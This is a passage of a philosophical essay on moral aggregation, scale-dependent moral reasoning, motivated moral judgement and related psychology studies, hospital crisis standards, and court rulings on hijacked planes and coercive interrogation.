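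Partial aggregation can also favour one option in every situation the agent might be in, even though everyone affected, without knowing which situation is actual, would prefer the other. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, imagines a captain with medicine for one of three islands. On the first, one person will die without it. On the second, 1,000 people will each lose an arm, and on the third, a million people will each lose a finger. Fog hides which island is nearest. The captain is equally likely to be near the first and able to reach the second, near the second and able to reach the third, or near the third and able to reach the first. In each position, partial aggregation favours the farther island. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever way the captain steers, and would wait less if the captain went to the nearer island, so everybody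 would vote for that one.

### People in suitcases

Constraints can conflict with everyone's prospects in the same way. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2023) discusses a case that also appears in the doctoral thesis *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020). Aye, Bea and Cee are each trapped in a suitcase. Two suitcases lie on a railway track in front of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Nobody knows who is where. A signaller can pull a lever that drops the third suitcase onto the track, which will kill the person inside and save the other two. Each person has a two-in-three chance of dying if the signaller does nothing and a one-in-three chance if she pulls the lever, so all three would want her to pull it.

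If everyone could see that Aye was on the footbridge, most deontologists would say that the signaller may not drop her. An attractive compromise is to let the signaller act when this improves everyone's prospects and apply the constraint otherwise. Nozick thought that constraints protect people from sacrifices that bring them no overbalancing good, and when nobody knows who is where, each person gains from the signaller's policy. The compromise also resembles how many people treat public decisions, where officials choose for patients they cannot identify.

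Kowalczyk shows that the compromise goes wrong when the signaller learns more along the way. Suppose the lever is rusty, so she has to push it from noon until the trolley arrives at 1:15, and the three people will look out of their suitcases at one. At noon, pushing is in everyone's interest, so she starts. At one she sees Aye on the footbridge, and now pushing is bad for Aye, so she stops. Two people die, and Aye has had a terrible fright for nothing. Walking away at noon would have been better for Aye and worse for nobody.

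She might try to plan ahead and not start what she knows she will not finish. But suppose the lever works instantly at any time, and if she kills the person at noon, the two survivors will have to listen to an hour of screaming that they would not hear if she waited until one. She knows that she will refuse to act once she can see who is there, so she pulls the lever at noon, making the survivors suffer so that she can avoid learning who is there. If she already knew who was where, she would even have a reason to take a pill that made her forget.

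The signaller might instead form a plan at noon and stick to it. Thomson once held a similar view, on which killing can be permissible if it was earlier to the advantage of everyone in the group and the only change since is that we know who will die. Sticking to the plan avoids both mistakes, but it makes what the signaller may do to Aye at one o'clock depend on what people knew at noon, or perhaps thirty years ago. Kowalczyk finds it hard to believe that such facts about the past could matter.

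#### From the programme back to the theft

Kowalczyk's more general argument applies to Carla and Dan. Suppose a coin toss will decide whose boiler is at risk, and Erica can take $100 from the other person to prevent the $150 loss. She can choose among four plans before the toss.

| Erica's plan | Carla's average gain | Dan's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the money | $0 | $0 |
| Take it only to help Carla | $75 | −$50 |
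| Take it only to help Dan | −$50 | $75 |
| Take it whoever needs help | $25 | $25 |

The two middle plans favour one person for no reason. The last plan is better for both people than the first, if they care about their average gain. So Erica should adopt the last plan and, if she is consistent, carry it out when the coin toss makes Carla the one who pays. Kowalczyk adds that it cannot matter whether people once did not know who would pay. If so, Erica should also take the $100 when no coin is tossed, which is the original theft.

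Anyone who accepts the defence based on public role can reject that last step, because history matters to whether a state treats people properly. A court may fine someone under a law in force when she acted, but not under one passed later, even if the fine is the same and does as much good. Similarly, a Carla who lived under the scheme before the toss had a chance to benefit from it, but the Carla whom Erica robs never did. Kowalczyk's doubts about the distant past are persuasive when a lone signaller happened not to know something, but less so when a state announced a rule in advance and people could rely on it.

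#### Refusing to pull the lever

In the blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) sees no plausible reply for deontologists. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that many of the examples concern a simple deontology that falls back on consequences, rather than pure deontology. That description fits the compromise. A stricter deontologist can refuse to pull the lever even when nobody knows who is where, so she never has to change her mind at one o'clock.

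Kowalczyk answers her with a case, adapted from Caspar Hare (a different philosopher from R. M. Hare), that divides the killing into steps that each look harmless. A second track runs beside the first, with another trolley and three suitcases of sand in the same positions. One button swaps Aye's suitcase with the matching one on the second track and drops whatever is on the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley. This cuts Aye's risk of death from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else, so it seems the signaller should press it. A second button moves Bea as well as Aye, and a third moves all three. Each further step improves one person's chances and leaves the others' unchanged. But pressing the third button amounts to dropping one of the three to save the other two.

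A strict deontologist could stop at the first button, because the second creates a two-in-three chance that one person dies as a means of saving another. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism", since Bea would gladly accept that risk for a better chance of surviving. The philosopher Kieran Setiya gives a more sympathetic reason to hesitate. He thinks people have a right against unwanted intervention even when it would benefit them, so the signaller may pull the original lever but doesn't have to. That seems a weak reason to leave Bea at a higher risk of death when she cannot speak and nobody doubts that she would consent.

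Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that we should not model risk in the same way in every case. When people whose claims might later conflict have a duty to waive them for one another's sake, Walen judges an act by the prospects it gives each person. If Aye, Bea and Cee had such a duty, a deontologist could approve of pulling the lever in the dark without approving of it in the light. She would still need to explain what the signaller should do when the suitcases open halfway through.

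Anna can use the argument from prospects for part of her decision. Suppose that people do not know whether they will one day need dialysis or a new hip, and that they judge their prospects by expected QALYs. A rule that pays for hips first may then be better for everyone. If Anna adopts the rule but makes an exception for each new kidney patient she meets, she will lose its benefits, much as the signaller does when she stops pushing. But Ben is already on dialysis, so he knows which treatment he needs, and closing his unit makes his prospects worse. The argument therefore supports a rule for people who have yet to fall ill much better than it supports ending Ben's treatment.

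## How easily can scale be chosen to fit a preferred conclusion?

An official whose work affects a friend can often choose whether a decision counts as private or public. Suppose Anna has promised Ben that she will keep his dialysis unit open. If they have quarrelled and she would be glad to escape the promise, she can tell herself that the unit is a line in a national budget, compare QALYs and close it. If they are as close as ever, she can tell herself that a promise to a friend is a private matter, judge it by loyalty and keep the unit open, although spending the money on hip replacements would yield nearly 1,400 more QALYs.

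The patients, the costs, the promise and Anna's moral view are the same in both versions. She holds that loyalty governs private matters and the total good governs policy. She applies this view correctly to each description of the case, but she chose the description to get the answer she wanted. If a verdict can depend on how we group acts, someone who cares about the verdict has a reason to prefer one grouping to another. She may not notice that this preference is affecting how she groups them, especially if, as Nagel observed, holding office already feels like a release from ordinary restraints.

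### Does a choice of theories help scoundrels?

In his 1990 attack on Stone's pluralism, Callicott warned that having several moral theories to choose from gives a person a "bag of tricks" for rationalising self-interest. Domsky gives the example of a pluralist who doesn't want to get wet and could choose a theory on which he should leave a bison in the river.

Callicott admitted in the same article that people can abuse single theories too. He thought moral philosophy is indeterminate enough for a skilled and unscrupulous advocate to justify almost anything. He also allowed that using several theories might enrich the moral lives of sincere people, which could make up for the temptation it poses to others. In 1999 he said he had never meant to call pluralists self-serving, only to say that their view creates an opportunity for self-serving choices.

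Domsky considers this the weakest of Callicott's objections. Callicott would have to connect pluralism with bad character, and Domsky sees no reason why unethical people would be drawn to such a difficult view in order to look ethical. A selfish person who held Callicott's own theory could do just as well by giving priority to whichever of his communities suited him. Domsky thinks the objection can succeed only if good people who are pluralists are unknowingly misled by selfishness more often than other good people. He doubts this because pluralists such as Stone seem painfully aware of their own deliberations.

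Domsky is probably right that scoundrels will misuse whatever theory they have. But a person who cheats with a single theory usually has to misstate something. If Anna were a utilitarian and wanted to keep the unit open, she would have to exaggerate its benefits, and an economist could check her figures. When she switches theories, all her figures can be correct, and nobody could catch her unless she had written down beforehand which decisions she counts as private. Psychologists also have some evidence, which Domsky didn't have, about good people who mislead themselves.

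### Principles that follow politics

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people favour consequentialism or deontology depending on which supports their political sympathies. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm him for a greater good. Of these, 87 percent said that race should not matter, and the same share said this of nationality. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ. So if a victim's race or nationality changed people's judgements, they would be violating their own standards.

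In the first experiment, participants read about a man who throws another man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half of them, the victim was called Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 people belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. For the others, he was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The researchers expected readers to assume that Chip was white and Tyrone was Black. Participants rated how justified and how moral the sacrifice was, and how much they agreed with general statements, such as that we should never kill innocent people even if the result would be better. The researchers combined these ratings into an index of support for consequentialism. Liberals scored higher on it when the victim was Chip, while more conservative participants scored about the same whichever name they read.

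That experiment varied both the victim and the people he would save, so the researchers ran another in which they changed only the victim's name. In this one, someone throws a badly injured man, who would die anyway, off a lifeboat that is about to sink. Liberals again supported the sacrifice more when the man was called Chip. The researchers asked some participants whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92 percent said no.

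Conservatives showed a similar pattern when participants read about a military attack that would foreseeably but unintentionally kill civilians. They were more willing to accept the deaths when Americans attacked and killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents attacked and killed Americans. In the last experiment, the researchers tried to create the sympathy. Before reading about the same attacks, participants unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words such as "flag" and "loyal" or words such as "diversity" and "equal". Those given the patriotic words were more willing to accept the deaths of Iraqis.

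The table lists the samples and the size of each effect. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no real effect.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Whose answers changed | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 88 students | The victim's name and the orchestra he would save | Liberals | 0.80 on the index (*p* = .002) |
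| 1b | 176 students and members of the public | The victim's name | Liberals | 0.38 on the index (*p* = .02) |
| 2 | 38 students | Which victim they read about first | Liberals | About 0.67 standard deviations (*p* = .05) |
| 3 | 144 students | Whether the dead civilians were Iraqi or American | Conservatives | 0.70 on the index (*p* = .01) |
| 4 | 92 students | Patriotic or multicultural words | Participants who read about Iraqi victims | 0.58 on the index, or 0.71 standard deviations (*p* < .05) |

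In Study 2, the students judged both trolley cases, one after the other. Liberals who read about Tyrone first were reluctant to sacrifice him and then equally reluctant to sacrifice Chip, while those who read about Chip first were more willing to sacrifice him and then equally willing to sacrifice Tyrone. The correlation between all the students' two answers was 0.98, and 24 of the 38 gave the same answer to both cases. Every student wrote that race should not matter. They were sincere about treating like cases alike, but the principle they applied to both cases depended on which one they read first.

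This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The samples were small and mostly students, and in four of the five studies the main statistical test gave a *p* value between .03 and .05, just under the usual cutoff. Results like these often shrink or disappear when someone repeats the experiment. The researchers also seem to have counted each person's two nearly identical answers in Study 2 as separate evidence, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known effects of unscrambling sentences, the method used in Study 4. Because the index mixes verdicts on a particular sacrifice with agreement with general principles, it doesn't show how much of the change was in the principles.

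Later work supports the general pattern more than these particular results. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (Voelkel and Brandt, 2018) reports two experiments with 958 participants and an analysis fixed in advance. The effect of people's politics on the moral values they endorsed depended on which group the questions were about. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study of debates about abortion, sex work and clothing rules, in which people often used arguments about harm strategically instead of sincerely. The trolley cases are fairly reliable. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, an entry in FORRT's online record of repeated experiments, reports that a large international project again found that people judge killing someone as a means to save others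 more harshly than killing someone as a side effect. The difference was 1.35 standard deviations, about half the size found in the original study.

### The same facts, seen differently

People's reliance on rules also changes when politics plays no part. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) gave 71 students fourteen dilemmas in which six people will die unless someone harms one of them or a bystander. Some versions raised the number in danger from six to twenty. Others kept it at six but added a vivid sentence, such as one describing a baby struggling to breathe while the reader smothers her to hide the group from soldiers. He scored answers from 0 (firm refusal to do the harm) to 1 (firm willingness).

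The average was 0.45 for the plain versions, 0.54 when twenty people were in danger and 0.37 with the vivid sentence. So one sentence of description moved people about as far as fourteen more lives did, in the opposite direction. Most moral theories count more lives as a reason for the harm, but the sentence added little that a reader could not have worked out. Without saying anything false, an official can put a frightened patient on the front of a report to help keep a dialysis unit open, or start with a table of costs to help close it.

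Bartels also asked students about officials' decisions. In one case, a disease will kill 600 children, and a vaccine would prevent those deaths but kill 480 children itself. One official gives the vaccine and another doesn't. Some participants had said earlier that causing such deaths was unacceptable however great the benefits. They judged the officials separately on a scale from 1 to 8, giving the one who vaccinated 2.2 and the one who didn't 3.6. About two months later, 32 of the original 48 students returned and judged the two officials side by side. Participants with the same absolute view now favored the official who vaccinated, 5.2 to 3.6.

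*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) reports a similar reversal among 300 people recruited online. In one case, a person can drop a man through a trapdoor to stop a runaway boxcar and save five workers. In the other, a person can divert a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of three. When participants read only one case, 75.5 percent would divert the boxcar and 41 percent would drop the man. Other participants read that both emergencies were happening at once and that they had time to use only one switch. Of these, 45 percent chose to drop the man, 18 percent chose to divert the boxcar and 37 percent did nothing.

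In two further experiments, the researchers got much the same result. When they told participants who had chosen to do nothing that this was no longer possible, most chose to drop the man. When separate groups rated how moral each act was, diverting scored 6.0 out of 10 and dropping 5.0, but a group that compared the two directly rated dropping slightly better. The researchers think that a comparison leads people to look for a principle they can state. Saving the most lives and never causing harm are both easy to state, but the distinction between intending a death and merely foreseeing it is much harder.

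Part of the change may be reasonable. If there is time to use only one switch, someone who diverts the boxcar lets five other people die, a consequence that did not exist when the case stood alone. Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, warn against treating every inconsistency between situations as bias or hypocrisy. They think people care about following their moral beliefs, but that context strongly affects which ones they apply. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* found that experience of how decisions turn out affects how far people rely on rules or cost–benefit reasoning. Participants in the two experiments of *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) learned unfamiliar moral rules through corrective feedback, and their preferences moved towards those rules when following them led to utilitarian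 choices. Anna could likewise switch methods because experience has taught her that each works better in its own setting, which is the two-level utilitarian's reason for switching.

Bartels varied the number of lives at stake, but none of these experiments directly tested whether participants would call a case private or public depending on which description suited them. Researchers could easily test this by giving half of the participants a reason to want to break a promise, then asking everyone whether the decision to keep it is a personal matter or a matter of policy.

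There is some reason to expect a stronger effect with scale than with race. When Uhlmann and colleagues asked students which facts about a victim should matter, 54 percent said that social distance should. Someone who realises that a name has influenced her will be embarrassed, but someone who realises that friendship has influenced her may think it should have. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* reports a similar attitude among participants, who felt justified in holding beliefs they found morally desirable even when they thought they lacked evidence for them. Telling Anna that loyalty is distorting her judgement may therefore achieve little.

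### What safeguards can and cannot stop

The simplest protection is to fix the rule for switching theories before a case arises. Anna could write down that she will judge every payment from the health budget by the same standard, whoever benefits. She could then no longer call the unit a private matter on the morning of the meeting. A rule that depends on her role is harder to bend than one that depends on how many people a decision affects. She could count either the unit's seventeen patients or the millions who use the health service, but it is usually clear whether she is signing as an official.

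Fixing the rule doesn't help if Anna wrote it with Ben in mind, and it doesn't ensure that she will keep to it. Stanley, Henne and Niemi (2021) asked some people to remember times when they had broken a moral principle, and others to remember times when somebody else had. Those who remembered their own violations agreed with the principle less strongly afterwards. If Anna has made an exception for a friend, she may start to think that the rule was too strict. Somebody else should therefore keep a copy of the rule, and Anna should need their approval to change it. Any change should preferably apply only to later cases.

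Anna can also judge the case at both scales before choosing between them. If loyalty and the total good support the same decision, it doesn't matter how she labels the case. If they conflict, her decision depends on the label, and she needs to justify it to the patients. Judging at both scales reveals this problem but doesn't solve it. The experiments on comparison suggest that it may also bias her judgement, since people who compared cases moved towards whichever principle was easiest to state, and a total of 1,500 QALYs is easier to state than what one owes a friend. The order in which she considers the scales may matter too, as order did for the students who read about Chip and Tyrone, so it would be better for two people to start at different scales and then compare their judgements.

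Swapping the parties is an old test of fairness. Anna could ask whether she would close the unit if the patient she had made the promise to were a stranger, or a friend she had not quarrelled with. She should keep the promise in the example when she changes the person, because a promise is a reason on many moral views and a quarrel usually isn't. But Study 2 suggests that this test can miss bias when one person does it alone and after the fact. The students met both victims, gave each the same treatment and could honestly say that race had made no difference, although it had influenced which treatment they gave to both. The researchers could see the bias only by comparing people who had started from different cases. A ministry could make a similar comparison by sending half of a panel a version of the file in which somebody else made the promise. It could also remove the names, though Anna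 would still recognise Ben's unit.

Having to state a reason publicly rules some reasons out. Anna could hardly announce that she is closing the unit because Ben insulted her. It also creates a record, so a journalist can point out that last year she called an identical promise a private matter. But people are good at finding respectable reasons, and Kara-Yakoubian's account of arguments about harm suggests that the stated reason need not be the real one. *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, by Effron, Epstude and Roese, describes one way people produce such reasons. They imagine how things might have gone otherwise and choose the alternative that excuses what they want to excuse. Anna could say that a different minister would have closed three units, or that with a better budget she would have closed none.

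Having to give reasons may also change the verdict. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports that people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, while people who thought about their intuitions did not. Thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to consequences in only one of three experiments. This is not an objection to asking for reasons, but requiring them may favour the side with a familiar rule to quote. A long run of published decisions is a better check than any one statement, because inconsistent labels show up only when cases are compared.

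The strongest protection against Anna's own motives is to let a colleague decide who has never met Ben and so has no quarrel or friendship with him. This doesn't remove any bias the two officials share, such as the political sympathies that influenced whole groups of participants in 2009. The colleague also still needs a moral theory to decide whether a predecessor's promise should count against a budget. And somebody has to recognize which cases should go to a colleague. If that is Anna, she can pass on the ones she doesn't care about and keep the rest.

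### Hospitals that announce the switch

American hospitals have a procedure for changing from one kind of medical ethics to another, and it combines several of these safeguards. Normally, a doctor does what is best for her own patient and doesn't take away his ventilator because somebody else would benefit more from it. In a disaster, a hospital may have too few ventilators, beds or nurses to treat everyone this way. Under crisis standards of care, staff then aim to do the most good for patients as a group, usually by saving as many lives as they can.

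The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, set out how to do this in guidance published in 2009 and 2012. It distinguished conventional, contingency and crisis care. In contingency care, hospitals improvise without making much difference to patients, for example by using recovery rooms as intensive care beds. In crisis care, shortages are so severe that some patients will get less than the usual standard. Hospitals are meant to watch indicators such as the number of free beds, and to agree in advance on the points at which they will act. Before they ration treatment, they should try to borrow equipment and transfer patients, and a state authority normally has to declare or approve the move to crisis care.

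The guidance also separates the doctor who treats a patient from the person who allocates treatment. New York's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic have a triage officer or committee decide who receives a ventilator, while the treating doctor supplies the medical facts. The triage officer ranks patients by their chance of survival, using a score based on how well their organs are working, and reviews them after 48 hours and again after 120. So although the hospital's ethics change, a doctor can stay loyal to her patient while the triage officer considers everyone, and neither has to think in both ways about the same patient.

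COVID-19 tested these plans, and declaring the switch was the difficult part. New York's hospitals filled up in the spring of 2020, but the state did not activate its ventilator guidelines. Doctors had to stretch staff and equipment without the official declaration or the rules that were supposed to protect them and their patients. Arizona activated its crisis standards in June 2020. Idaho activated its own in September 2021, first in the north and within two weeks statewide, and ended them in most areas that November.

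A trigger doesn't prevent self-interested decisions if the people who control it have something to gain. A governor has a motive to wait too long, because declaring a crisis means admitting that the state's hospitals cannot cope. A hospital may want an early declaration because it can bring protection from lawsuits. The period before the declaration is probably the most dangerous, because doctors are already rationing care while everyone still calls it normal.

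Publishing the plans did help, because it gave people a chance to object to a rule before triage officers applied it. Alabama had an older plan under which hospitals could refuse ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Disability groups complained, and the state withdrew it in April 2020 after federal civil rights officials intervened. But a public, fixed and impartially applied rule can still be unfair. Researchers found during the pandemic that the organ score overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, so a triage officer who followed it faithfully could have given some of them too low a priority.

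Crisis standards are also an unusual kind of switch because a shortage triggers them. A small hospital with eleven patients and ten ventilators can reach that point, while a much larger one with spare machines does not. When there is enough for everyone, doing the best for each patient rarely conflicts with doing the best for all of them, so a doctor could accept both aims throughout and regard the declaration as a change in circumstances. Anna cannot copy the arrangement completely, because her budget is short every year and a rule that switched to totals during shortages would never switch back. But she could have a colleague act as triage officer and decide about Ben's unit, while she argues openly for him as a friend.

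## Could virtues or rules suit the largest problems better than calculation?

As a shortage worsens, hospitals that adopt crisis standards shift from loyalty to individual patients towards maximizing total benefit. Most people who use different moral theories at different scales make a similar shift as decisions get larger. But there are good arguments for doing the opposite, calculating when a decision is small and its effects are easy to see, and relying on steady character or fixed rules when it involves millions of people.

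### Virtues for a warming planet

Dale Jamieson (2007), in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, argues for part of this arrangement from utilitarian premises. He calls utilitarianism a "universal emulator" because a utilitarian should lie, steal or even adopt Aristotle's ethics whenever that brings about the best results. Jamieson thinks climate change and other global environmental problems call for Aristotle's approach. Each person adds a tiny amount to the damage, and whether it does any good to stop seems to depend on what billions of others do. People who calculate therefore make their own conduct depend on everyone else's, and each can find a reason to carry on. Jamieson thinks we would get better results if people generally acted well whatever others did. For him, virtues are traits that produce action without a calculation each time, although a virtuous person may still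 deliberate.

Suppose Anna's household is one of 1,000 around a lake, and each can treat its sewage for £100 a year. The lake stays clean if at least 500 households pay, and otherwise it dies. A clean lake is worth £500 a year to each household, or £500,000 in all. Anna wants the best total for all the households, not just the best result for her own. Her £100 makes a difference only if exactly 499 others pay. If 300 others pay, the lake will die anyway, and if 800 do, it will survive anyway. If every household reasons this way and is sure the number won't be close to 499, none will pay.

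| How households decide | Households that pay | Cost | Value of the lake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calculate, and are sure the number won't be close | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 400 pay whatever others do, and the rest never pay | 400 | £40,000 | £0 | −£40,000 |
| 600 pay whatever others do, and the rest never pay | 600 | £60,000 | £500,000 | £440,000 |
| All pay whatever others do | 1,000 | £100,000 | £500,000 | £400,000 |

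A habit of cleaning up after oneself works far better here than calculation, provided that enough people have it. If only 400 households do, the lake dies anyway and they have wasted £40,000. This is presumably why Jamieson says only that people should "generally" not let their conduct depend on what others do. But Anna's habit may also do good that her calculation left out, since neighbours who see her pay may start paying too. Jamieson presents his account partly as a description of what utilitarians would have to be like for useful social norms to emerge.

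### Do small contributions count for nothing?

A utilitarian can answer that Anna has calculated badly. If she thinks every number of paying neighbours from 0 to 999 is equally likely, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that exactly 499 will pay and that her £100 will save a lake worth £500,000. On average, her payment adds £500 to the total good, five times what it costs, so she should pay, and so should every household with the same beliefs.

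In general, Anna should pay if the chance that her payment is decisive is greater than one in 5,000. The chance can be much smaller than that. If each of the other households independently has a 30 percent chance of paying, the chance that exactly 499 of them will pay is far less than one in a trillion trillion. But Anna would need to know her neighbours very well to be confident of that 30 percent.

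The excuse fails completely if there is no threshold. Suppose each household that doesn't treat its sewage does £500 of damage, which costs each of the 1,000 households 50p. A selfish household won't spend £100 on treatment to save itself 50p, but a utilitarian one will spend it to prevent the full £500 of damage, whatever the others do. Climate change is closer to this version, because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming to whatever everyone else has caused.

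So calculation doesn't excuse everyone, at least if they do it properly and care about the total. Jamieson's argument is more persuasive as a claim about how people behave. Most of us treat a very small effect as no effect, don't know how much harm a particular car journey does, and would like to believe it does none. Someone used to living modestly avoids all three problems.

The philosopher James Griffin points out that somebody still has to work out which character traits do the most good. Jamieson accepts this, and says that any theory concerned with both character and consequences will have the same difficulty. Choosing these traits is easier than calculating the effects of every journey, because people can do it in advance.

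Jamieson also considers an objection from psychological research suggesting that people's circumstances predict their behaviour better than their character does. He replies that he isn't committed to the view that virtues exist entirely inside a person, independent of context. This reply seems too quick, because his proposal needs people who continue to do their part when their neighbours stop, and the research casts doubt on that kind of steadiness. Cultivating the right virtue might help. Jamieson suggests cooperativeness, which he thinks nearly all ancient and modern writers on the virtues have neglected.

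Jamieson judges traits by their results, so his view is a form of two-level utilitarianism and doesn't support changing the moral criterion. It does show that someone who accepts utilitarianism for large problems may have good reason not to think like a utilitarian about them.

### Hayek's two worlds

The households could also protect the lake by agreeing on a rule that everyone has to treat their sewage, so that nobody has to guess what the neighbours will do. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for rules in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He thought that large societies depend on them because nobody knows enough to manage without them.

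Hayek calls the network of trade, law and custom that lets huge numbers of strangers cooperate the "extended order". In a family or a small band, people know one another, mostly agree on what they want and can see what would help. In the extended order, we serve people we don't know exist. The knowledge needed to do this well is scattered among millions of people, and no planning agency could collect it. Markets let us use it anyway, as long as people respect property and keep their contracts. Hayek therefore thinks strangers gain by not treating one another as neighbours. If we responded to every charitable appeal in the media, he says, we would neglect the work we are best at and probably become tools of particular interest groups.

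Hayek writes that we would destroy civilisation if we applied the rules of the small group to it, and crush our intimate groups if we always applied the rules of the extended order to them, so we have to live in "two sorts of world at once". This defends following different rules at different scales, but it reverses part of the usual pairing. *The Problem of Living in Two Worlds*, a short essay on Hayek's book, explains that a small society can plan for shared goals, while in the extended order we cannot know how our actions affect distant people and must rely on abstract rules. For example, a family deciding how to care for a grandmother aims at a result, whereas a court enforcing a debt does not ask whether the money would do more good if the debtor kept it.

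Hayek does not always treat his two worlds as equals. Two pages later he calls the feelings that resist the restraints of civilisation "anachronistic", although he has just said that families still need solidarity and altruism. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2019) also criticises him for often contradicting his own teaching about the two worlds.

He defends abstract rules by their consequences, because he thinks following them generally benefits the community more than most direct attempts to help. But he doesn't think anyone calculated this. In his view, groups that happened to adopt better rules prospered and grew, and the rules spread with them. He accepts that this history doesn't prove every surviving rule good, and says only that it puts the burden of proof on reformers.

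That caution is reasonable for old problems but less helpful for new ones. The rules of property and contract developed long before anyone knew that burning coal warms the climate. If nobody owns the lake, all 1,000 households can kill it while respecting one another's property and keeping their contracts. Somebody has to propose a new rule and compare its likely results with those of the alternatives.

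Hayek's argument about knowledge is strong against planning a whole economy but much weaker against counting the results of Anna's health budget, because someone has to divide the money even if her figures are imperfect. Goodin also wants officials to govern by general rules, but he trusts them to choose those rules according to the results the rules produce.

Hayek's one exception is a temporary emergency that endangers everyone, when he says common goals can unite a large society. Crisis standards in hospitals fit this description fairly well, since they end when the shortage does.

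### Hijacked planes

The highest courts in two countries have had to decide how far an emergency releases a government from its rules. In January 2003, an armed man took control of a small plane, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he then landed without a fight. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane, but only if someone intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it.

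Six frequent air travellers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The judges held that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would treat them as "mere objects" in an operation to save others. They dismissed the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding as "an entirely preposterous fiction". They answered the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway by saying that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains. The state also has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means.

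The court added that a minister would usually be guessing. The pilots' association said that information about a hijacked plane is vague even in perfect weather, and that the hijackers' aims generally remain speculation until the end. But uncertainty alone would not justify the ruling. Suppose a plane with 200 people on board may be heading for a building with 1,000 people inside. Shooting it down kills 200. Waiting kills 1,200 if the threat is real and nobody if it isn't. A minister who wanted the fewest deaths on average would shoot whenever the chance of an attack was above one in six. The judges were applying a constraint that they thought bound the state even when many more lives were at stake on the ground.

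The judges may have described the constraint incorrectly. They said that the state would kill the passengers "as a means to save others", but the air force would have the same reason to fire if the passengers weren't there. The passengers' deaths look more like a side effect, as when somebody diverts a trolley. The ruling is easier to defend as a limit on what a law may declare. The judges held that parliament may not classify the deliberate killing of blameless people as lawful, and they expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway.

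The judges also left open whether citizens could have a duty to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself, a case that resembles Walzer's supreme emergency. They had no moral objection to shooting down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only attackers, who could save themselves by turning back. But they struck down the provision even for those cases because, on their reading, the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons to prevent this kind of disaster.

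### Interrogators and a ticking bomb

In Israel, the General Security Service questioned terrorism suspects under directives that permitted "moderate physical pressure" to save lives. Interrogators shook suspects violently, or tied them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads while loud music played. One man died after interrogators shook him. These methods were meant to prevent terrorist attacks, which killed 121 people between January 1996 and May 1998.

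The government relied on a defence in criminal law for people who do what is immediately necessary to save a life. If an interrogator commits no crime when he uses force to find a bomb, it argued, his superiors may tell him in advance when to do so. The Supreme Court of Israel, in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), rejected that inference. It accepted that an interrogator on trial might successfully plead necessity, even if the bomb was not due to explode for weeks, as long as the danger was certain and he had no alternative. But it held that the defence covers an individual's improvised response to an event nobody could predict, so it cannot support general instructions. (A summary published with one English translation gets this backwards, but Jewish Virtual Library's *Judgment Concerning Legality of GSS Interrogation Methods* agrees with the ruling.)

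The court said that only parliament could grant the state this power, by a law that met constitutional limits, and took no position on whether parliament should. Its president, Aharon Barak, wrote that a democracy must sometimes fight "with one hand tied behind its back". Another judge, Yaakov Kedmi, agreed that the directives were illegal but wanted to suspend the judgment for a year. During that time, interrogators could have used exceptional methods in ticking-bomb cases if the attorney general approved.

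The ruling allows one frightened person to act on consequences and ask for understanding afterwards, while the institution must follow the rule. This nearly reverses the view that individuals should follow rules and governments should weigh consequences. There is good reason for this, because an interrogator who expects to defend himself in court has to be sure of his facts. A service with standing permission is likely to get used to force and find more and more cases that seem to qualify, as with the bombing of German cities.

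Later history suggests this arrangement is hard to maintain. The attorney general issued guidelines in 1999 on when not to prosecute, and the service then wrote its own on consulting superiors before using "special means". In 2012, interrogators used such means on a man suspected of knowing where Hamas had hidden weapons. The Supreme Court of Israel, in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), found the service's guidelines consistent with the 1999 ruling. Elena Chachko (2018), in *Tabish v. Attorney General and the Legal Framework Governing Physical Coercion*, explains that the court saw the guidelines as a procedure for consultation, not as permission in advance. She thinks such a procedure undermines the 1999 ruling, though she concedes it would be senseless to forbid interrogators to consult anyone.

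Chachko also reports that interrogators have used physical methods much less since 1999, so the ruling may have done some good. But the necessity defence still protects officials. The UN Committee against Torture, in its *Concluding observations on the 6th periodic report of Israel* (2025), objected to this protection and to the continued use of undisclosed "special means".

Both cases are evidence against the idea that a decision should be made by comparing totals simply because it is public and many lives depend on it. They don't show that ministries should stop comparing totals when they divide money, because both are about what a state may do to people in its power.

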